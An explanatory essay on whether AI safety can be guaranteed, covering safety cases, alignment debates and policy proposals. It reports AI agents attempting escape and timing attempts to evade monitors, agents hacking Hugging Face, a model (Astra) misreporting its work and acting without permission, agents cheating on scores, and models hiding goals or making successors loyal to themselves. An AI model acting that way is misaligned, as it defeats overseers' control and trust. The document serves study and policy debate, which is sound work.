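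Suppose a developer wants to run a coding agent for 90 days on computers with no internet connection. The top claim is that the chance of the agent damaging any outside computer in that time is at most 1 in 1,000. The table shows the rest of the case, with invented numbers.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|
| The agent will try to get out at most ten times | Logs from an earlier run, and tests that tempt it to escape | It may have recognised the tests |
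| The monitor misses at most 1% of attempts | The monitor caught all 300 attempts that staff staged | A real attempt may look different |
| At most 1% of the attempts it misses get past the barriers | Specialists tried 300 attacks, and all failed | The agent may find a flaw that the specialists missed |

Together, the sub-claims support the top claim:

$$10 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.001$$

The calculation assumes that the agent does not time its escape attempts to evade the monitor. If it tries to escape only when it has found a way to hide, the monitor might miss half its attempts, which would raise the bound to 10 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 5%.

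The argument itself may also be wrong. Suppose reviewers think there is a 2% chance that one of its premises is badly mistaken. Then the most they can conclude is that

$$\Pr(\text{damage}) \le \Pr(\text{damage} \mid \text{sound argument}) + \Pr(\text{unsound argument}) = 0.001 + 0.02$$

or 2.1%. Improving the monitor would barely change this figure, but finding and fixing a mistaken premise could change it a lot. A proof can help by supporting a sub-claim, such as the claim that a firewall blocks all outgoing connections, but it leaves the other sub-claims as uncertain as before.

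### OpenAI's proposal

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

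The proposed technical safeguards aim to make the model behave well, contain it if it does not, and detect any attempt to escape. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes many of them. Developers would check training tasks by hand and with AI agents, so that training does not reward cheating. They would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. They would withhold a model's written reasoning from the programs that score it, because training on that reasoning could teach the model to hide its plans. Developers would attack their own barriers using partly trained versions of the model. A live monitor would alert a person on call and pause the run if it detected dangerous behaviour. Developers would store records in a form that the agents cannot alter.

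The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz outlines the management side in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026). Staff would write down their objections in advance, and the research lead, head of safety and chief scientist would have to approve a run. After an incident, the company would look for the cause and publish what it found.

These guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model inside or outside the company. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company therefore trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out.

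OpenAI has held back at least one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it fell short of the company's standards. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Those results were enough to stop the release, although good results would not have shown that the model was safe.

Independent researchers expect a safety case to provide only limited assurance. Feakins and colleagues use a definition in which a safety case shows that a system is acceptably safe in a given context, so a case for one training run is little evidence that a public release would be safe. Mowshowitz thinks following OpenAI's full list would be far better than current practice, but he doubts that it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worries about relying on a list of known risks. He also wants developers to count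 an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. In the coding example, a developer who recorded only successful escapes could badly underestimate how often the agent tries to escape.

### How hard ordinary alignment is

Developers could rely less on barriers if they were confident that their models were aligned. Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, who lead alignment work at Anthropic, agree that current models are much better aligned than many people feared, but that nobody has solved alignment for systems that people cannot understand.

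Leike is the more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he relies mainly on automated audits, in which one AI puts the model in a situation that could prompt misbehaviour, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges how it behaves. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved greatly between May and November 2025, and models from OpenAI and Google also improved. He was struck by how well simple fixes worked. Anthropic added some training data to discourage behaviour such as blackmail, and the rate of such behaviour in tests fell to roughly zero.

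Two months earlier, Hubinger had argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that such failures are the easy ones because people can see them. The models often wrote out their bad intentions, and researchers could invent situations that revealed them. He expects more trouble when a model's work is too complicated for people to check.

He worries most about training models on long tasks in the real world. Suppose a developer trains an AI to run a business and rewards it for profit over several years. Money and influence help with almost any long-term goal, so training favours a model that seeks them. If the model develops goals of its own, it has a reason to behave well during training so that nobody changes them. Rewards based only on results then do nothing to change those goals, because the model already gets good results.

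In early 2024, Hubinger put the chance that this would be a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He gave 10–15% to training that brings out a misaligned "persona", a character the model has learned to imitate, and 5–10% to misalignment from the initial training on text. He has since lowered the last figure to 1–5%. Even the upper ends of the 2024 estimates add up to only 50%, so he considered the problem "hard" but not hopeless.

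Leike reports little progress in 2025 on hard tasks with no clear right answer. But he thinks developers only need an AI that they can trust and that is as good as they are at alignment research. He thinks they will still be able to read that AI's work, and that it can then help them align its successors, so they do not have to align a superintelligence themselves.

Hubinger calls this a very good plan, but he thinks people will still have to do much of the hard research and that a race between companies may leave too little time. In a reply to a reader, he says the plan could fail even if a misaligned model lacked the power to take over the world, because developers could use the model to design its successor, and it could make that successor loyal to itself.

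Another problem, raised by a commenter on Leike's essay, is that copies of one model may all miss the same flaw. Human scientists correct many of their mistakes because different groups make different ones.

Other researchers have become more optimistic. Transformer reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, who started ARIA's programme on guaranteed safety, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, says that basic methods for overseeing AI have worked better than he expected, but he thinks many will stop working once models far exceed human ability.

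The evidence from later in 2026 is more mixed. GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, so newer models are not always better aligned. Anthropic investigated cybersecurity incidents involving its models and reported that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. This weakens Leike's case, which relies heavily on audits. But Anthropic also found that one problem, which it calls biased reasoning, had become less common in newer models. Overall, the evidence supports Leike's claim that developers can fix the failures they see, but it doesn't show that they can see all the serious ones.

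### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do some of this repair work. They chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery of users' opinions, and compliance with harmful requests in disguise. For each one, they picked a small open model that showed it, with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The experiment then went as follows:

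1. Five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results.
2. An agent proposed a training method, and a separate AI monitor checked the code for shortcuts, such as copying answers from a stronger model.
3. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received its scores on three to five tests.
4. The researchers later tried the best methods on a test that the agents had never seen, in open-ended audits, and on larger models.

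They measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

An improvement from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, closes 75% of the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of this percentage across the tests. The mean is zero if the score on any test fails to improve, so an agent gained nothing by raising one score at the expense of another.

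The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The methods also improved scores on the hidden tests and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In the audits, the models were safer in almost every comparison.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for every failure. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people closed 20%. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

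The methods had drawbacks that the experiment could easily miss. Scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 points for five of them. The experiment's check for lost abilities could reliably detect only falls of more than about 11 to 13 points.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours aligning an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. The model then reached 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples.

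This is good evidence that AI can take over some routine alignment work, but it is not close to a guarantee. The agents could improve only what a test measured, and Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no test. After its cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic added a hacking exercise with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. That should help it catch the same failure again, but it does not reveal what else is missing from the tests.

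A perfect score would not rule out the known failures either. The tests had about 200 examples on average, and finding no failures in 200 examples is evidence only that the failure rate is at most about 1.5%. The researchers also did not check whether the improvements persist after extensive further training on other tasks.

The researchers also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents retrained the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods involved cheating, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection. An agent that optimized harder for its score might tamper with the scoring itself.

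### Six goals compared

The table applies the eight criteria for feasibility to the two strong goals and four weaker ones.

| Criterion | Verified alignment in open settings | Verified component | Quantified risk bound | Time-limited operation with a fallback | Costlier misuse | Permanent worldwide prevention of misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal can be stated | Not yet | Yes | Yes, if people can count the harm | Yes, if there is a safe state | Yes | Yes, for a named harm |
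| An instance exists | Unknown | Yes | Yes, for narrow systems | Yes, for narrow systems | Yes | None known |
| It can be found | Disputed | Yes, for small programs | Often | Often | Yes | No known way |
| It can be checked | Not by tests alone | Yes | For modest failure rates | While its assumptions hold | Roughly | No |
| It is affordable | Unknown | Yes, if small | Depends on the rate | Usually | Yes | Disputed |
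| It comes in time | Disputed | Yes | Yes, for modest rates | Yes | Yes | No |
| It survives non-cooperation | Only for that system | Yes, for what it protects | Only for that system | Only for that system | Partly | No |
| It lasts | Only with rechecking | While its assumptions hold | Until the system or its use changes | No, by design | Only with upkeep | No known way |

People disagree most about the entries for verified alignment. Yampolskiy doubts that a solution exists, while Leike thinks alignment increasingly looks solvable. But Leike hopes for a model that people have good reason to trust, rather than for a proof. Developers might therefore build an aligned model in time without being able to verify that it is aligned.

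A risk bound for a general-purpose model is also controversial, because a model that detects it is being tested can fail less often than it would in real use. Evidence from the model's internal activity may help, but nobody has a reliable way to turn it into a numerical estimate of risk.

A fallback needs a safe state to return to. A power grid has one, which is why engineers can prove properties of its backup controller. The safe state is less clear for an AI agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system. Stopping the agent might leave doctors with two incomplete sets of records, and a fallback cannot take back an email the agent has already sent.

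Making misuse harder is only partly effective when not everyone cooperates, since an attacker who finds one company's safeguards too difficult to break may use an open-weight model instead. People disagree about whether permanently preventing misuse worldwide would be too burdensome, mainly because they differ on how much surveillance they would accept.

### Whether a weaker goal is enough

Achieving a goal can still leave too much risk. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible, but that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. For example, if AI carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and people would accept 1 in 100 million, cutting the risk to 1% would save many lives on average but still leave the risk a million times too high.

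*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argues that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising stakes. If a model's failure rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 while people use it 20 times as much, the number of failures doubles. If each failure also does more damage because the model controls more important systems, total harm more than doubles.

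These are good reasons not to substitute a weaker goal for a strong one, but weaker goals still have value. Greenblatt thinks international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and that the risk depends greatly on how hard people try. The measures he has in mind don't have to be perfect to make a large difference.

Whether a weaker goal is enough depends on what harm remains possible outside its limits. Making misuse more expensive may be enough to stop most fraud, but not terrorism. A 90-day limit may be enough for an agent that schedules deliveries, because its mistakes mostly end when it stops, but not for an agent that spends those 90 days writing the training code for its successor. A flaw it hides in that code could affect every later model, so the safety case would have to cover those models too.

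## What follows if a guarantee cannot be had

Some people who think that nobody can guarantee the safety of advanced AI conclude that nobody should build it. Roman Yampolskiy is a prominent defender of this view. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can guarantee that an AI above some level of ability is safe.
2. When humanity's survival is at stake, nothing less than a guarantee is enough.
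3. Therefore nobody should build AI above that level.

His technical argument for the first premise is much stronger against a universal checker than against a proof about one carefully chosen design. The second premise is a moral claim, and without it the lack of a guarantee would be no more of an objection to AI than to aeroplanes.

### Yampolskiy's proposed ban

Yampolskiy presented his conclusion to British parliamentarians in December 2025, in evidence for the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025). He wants Britain to declare uncontrolled general superintelligence a national security threat, ban its development at home and seek a worldwide ban, using existing rules on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as the model. He would allow research to restart if people learned to control such a system indefinitely, but he has argued that they cannot,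 which implies that the ban would be permanent.

He would still allow narrow AI, such as Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold. He suggests distinguishing narrow systems from general ones by their training data, since a general system needs nearly all the data there is, while a narrow biological one might need only DNA.

This exception is hard to reconcile with his second premise. A system trained on DNA might help someone design a pandemic virus, and nobody can guarantee that it won't. If nothing short of a guarantee is enough when survival is at stake, he should want to ban that system too. His ban would not provide a guarantee either, because someone could break it, and he told the committee that such measures would at best delay the problem. In practice he accepts some risk and favours the ban because he thinks it would make the risk much smaller. That may be a good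 reason for a ban, but it depends on how large the risk is, not on whether a guarantee is possible.

### MIRI's grounds for a halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, also wants to stop the development of superintelligence, but its case does not require a proof of impossibility. Its paper *The Problem* (2024) argues that AI will not stop improving at the human level, that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, that these would very probably be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethal. It cites AlphaGo Zero as an example of how quickly AI can pass the human level, since the system went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. The paper concludes that the expected outcome of building superintelligence with anything like current methods is human extinction.

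If engineers had convincing evidence that a new design had only a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction, Yampolskiy's second premise would still rule out building it. MIRI's argument would not apply, because extinction would not be the expected outcome.

MIRI's argument therefore depends on how likely disaster is, and experts disagree about that. *The Problem* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and on another occasion more than 50%. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who gave evidence alongside Yampolskiy, rated his worry at four or five out of ten, but told the committee it should still listen to "the 11s".

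A 10% chance of extinction could justify a halt even though survival would be more likely. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues for preventing superintelligence because leading scientists warn that it could cause extinction.

### Whether only a guarantee is enough

People accept some risk from everything else, including each other. Smith (2026), in *The Guarantee Is a Chimera*, points out that nobody can guarantee that a person will never cross a red line, and claims that the same is true of neural networks, for the same reasons. Governments still entrust nuclear weapons to military officers, and they reduce the risk with safeguards such as requiring two officers to agree before a launch.

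Two copies of one model are more likely to share a flaw than two human officers are. This is a reason to hold AI to a stricter standard than people, but not to require zero risk.

A bigger problem for the second premise is that not building AI has risks too. Humanity might die out in a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented. If people must reject every option that leaves some chance of extinction, they must reject both building AI and not building it.

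Yampolskiy could reply that the rule covers only risks that people create, not those they fail to prevent. Many people think that killing someone is worse than failing to save them. But for this reply to work, the difference would have to outweigh everything else, so people would have to turn down an AI with a one in a billion chance of causing extinction even if it would remove a 1% chance of extinction from other causes.

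There are still good reasons to be much stricter about extinction than about ordinary accidents. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it and would prevent the births of everyone who might have lived later.

Consent also matters, because most of the 8 billion people who would bear the risk from AI have had no say in it, whereas airline passengers choose to fly. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent is too demanding, because people with diseases that AI might cure have not consented to a ban either. It is more realistic to demand that governments answerable to the public, rather than companies, make the decision.

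### An example with numbers

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the probability of disaster. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year for 20 years, which would save 300 million lives. Suppose also that it has a probability p of killing everyone before it saves anyone. If only the lives of people alive today matter, building it saves lives on average when

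$$(1-p)\times 300 \text{ million} > p \times 8 \text{ billion} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < \frac{300}{8{,}300} \approx 3.6\%$$

| Chance of extinction, p | Average deaths caused | Average deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 300 million |
| 1% | 80 million | 297 million |
| 3.6% | about 289 million | about 289 million |
| 10% | 800 million | 270 million |
| 50% | 4 billion | 150 million |

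In the first row, following a zero-risk rule would mean giving up 300 million lives to avoid an average of eight deaths.

The decision depends mainly on p. Even if AI saved twice as many people, the break-even point would rise only to about 7%, while estimates of p range from below 1% to above 90%. Building the AI would be a good choice at 0.1%, but a bad one at Hinton's lower figure of 10%, even without an impossibility theorem.

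p is also the hardest number to estimate. Mollick told the committee that in 2022, the best forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

Counting future people makes the limit stricter. If extinction also prevented a trillion future lives, the break-even value of p would fall to about 0.03%. But AI might protect future people too. If it also removed a 1% chance of extinction from other causes, building it would be better as long as p was below roughly 1%, no matter how far the number of future lives exceeded a trillion.

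Waiting is a third option. In this example, each year of delay results in 15 million deaths, or about 0.19% of everyone alive. A year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers p by more than about 0.19 percentage points. If ten years of research cut p from 5% to 1%, the delay would prevent 320 million deaths on average and cause 150 million. If researchers learned nothing in those ten years, the delay would cause those 150 million deaths without preventing any.

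### Delay and continuous management

Some AI executives now support slowing down. LBC reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to develop AI at a "balanced rate", and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported him. In a second essay in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, Amodei proposed laws on testing, auditing and independent evaluation, as well as measures to manage the pace of development.

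Governments have been less willing. When members of the House of Lords called for an international moratorium on superintelligence, the technology minister Liz Lloyd answered that Britain could best protect itself by leading in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, 2026, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*). Her argument has some merit, since a country without AI expertise would find it harder to defend itself against other countries' systems. But if every country reasons this way, they will race each other, and p may rise for all of them.

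A ban or delay also has to define what it forbids. Some proposals would pause *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether this would include using a coding agent to improve the software that trains a model. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and is wary of new regulation, doubts that anyone could tell what such a ban prohibits. This makes a ban harder to draft but not necessarily unworkable, because a law could use a cruder test, such as how much computing power a company uses. Such a test would forbid some safe work and permit some dangerous work, as a speed limit does with driving.

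Another response is to manage AI's risks continually. Großmann's argument that nobody can verify alignment once and for all supports this approach. Mollick recommends a fast-moving public body that follows the latest models closely, because people often cannot foresee a technology's harms. He said that ChatGPT's makers had no idea it would disrupt education.

A panel appointed by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has proposed letting state officials order an emergency shutdown if a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Developers would also have to show that they can shut their models down, and they would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

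Managing the risk works well if harm starts small and people can still stop it, but not if a system can copy itself to other computers before anyone shuts it down. People have to decide in advance how much risk they will accept from such a system.

### Acceptable risk and the power to stop

At present, AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether their models are safe enough to release. According to the Society for Computers & Law, they told British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that they use different safety thresholds and judge their own systems against them.

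In its November 2026 report, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, starting with the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds. It concluded that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The AI Security Institute would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits.

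The committee also wants the regulator to have the power to pause high-risk training and testing, prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody can control. The power over training matters because a model can do harm before its release, for example by escaping from a test. Developers would have to reassess a system after any important change to its abilities, safeguards or use. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session.

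Limits of this kind avoid the main weakness of Yampolskiy's argument because they do not require zero risk. They also support a different argument for stopping:

1. Nobody should build a system unless they can show that its risk is below a limit set by the public.
2. Nobody can show this yet for superintelligence.
3. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence yet.

The second premise does not depend on an impossibility theorem, and it would stop being true if safety research succeeded. The difficulty is choosing the limit and judging whether a system meets it. Nobody can measure a one in a million chance of extinction from how often extinctions have occurred, so a regulator would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a safety case.

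Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, uses more absolute language. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Taken literally, this is a strong guarantee with no end date. He proposes more ordinary measures, such as openness about risks, prompt incident reporting and independent checks on developers.

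Burnham hopes the G20 countries will sign an agreement in November 2027. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he told MPs the AI Security Institute believes, but is not certain, that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to control it. President Trump, whose country has many of the leading AI companies, has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

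### Anthropic's promise to pause

Without a public limit, a company can set its own limit and promise to stop if it cannot meet it. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind what the policy required. It was promising adequate safeguards, not guaranteed safety.

Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it committed to publishing plans for improving safety and regular reports on the risks of its models. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research.

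Critics replied that a promise to stop is most useful when stopping is hard, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise at just such a time. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found the change understandable, but he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever prompting a warning.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because one company's pause may do little good if its rivals continue. But every leading company could give the same reason, and then none would pause, even if they all thought the risk was too high. Anthropic could instead have promised to pause if its main rivals did the same. A company that makes this promise loses little if its rivals refuse, and it makes it easier for them to agree. A regulator that can stop every company in a country at once solves more of the problem, although companies abroad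 could carry on.

### Whether a proof would change policy

A proof that safety guarantees are impossible might not persuade governments to ban superintelligence, though some people hope it would. Rice's theorem ruled out a universal checker of program behavior in 1953, and developers were still able to build today's AI because they never claimed to have such a checker.

A stronger theorem might show that nobody can prove the safety of any AI above a certain level. The theorem would have to define that level and what counts as safe, and a company could answer that its system did not meet the definitions, or that it was 99.9% confident in the system without a proof. The theorem would be decisive only if the law already required a proof of safety, because that requirement would then become a ban. Most of the work of getting the ban would be persuading a government to pass such a law.

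Many supporters of a ban already want one without proof that safety guarantees are impossible. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, quotes a British lawmaker who wants a ban because superintelligence would be a rogue power "under no one's command". In the United States, public opinion already favours stricter rules, and the main obstacle is political. Wiblin writes that the Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate and at least 250 in the House of Representatives. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so even if every Democrat backed a strict AI law, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. An impossibility proof or a serious accident might persuade a few of them.

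A proof that control cannot be guaranteed could have more effect on countries that are racing to build superintelligence because each expects to control its own. If they all accepted the proof, winning the race would be less attractive, and a treaty might be easier to reach. But a government willing to take a 1% risk of losing control for a military advantage would still want to race.

Talk of impossibility can also become an excuse for doing less. A company might say that because no safeguard is perfect, nobody should blame it when a weak one fails. An opponent of regulation might reject a rule on reporting incidents because it would not make AI completely safe. Yampolskiy wrote in his 2022 paper that his impossibility results should not lead safety researchers to give up. He thinks people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and that this is much better than doing nothing.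 If he is right, partial safety has value even when survival is at stake, and a developer who admits that a guarantee is impossible still has to say how much risk remains and why anyone should accept it.
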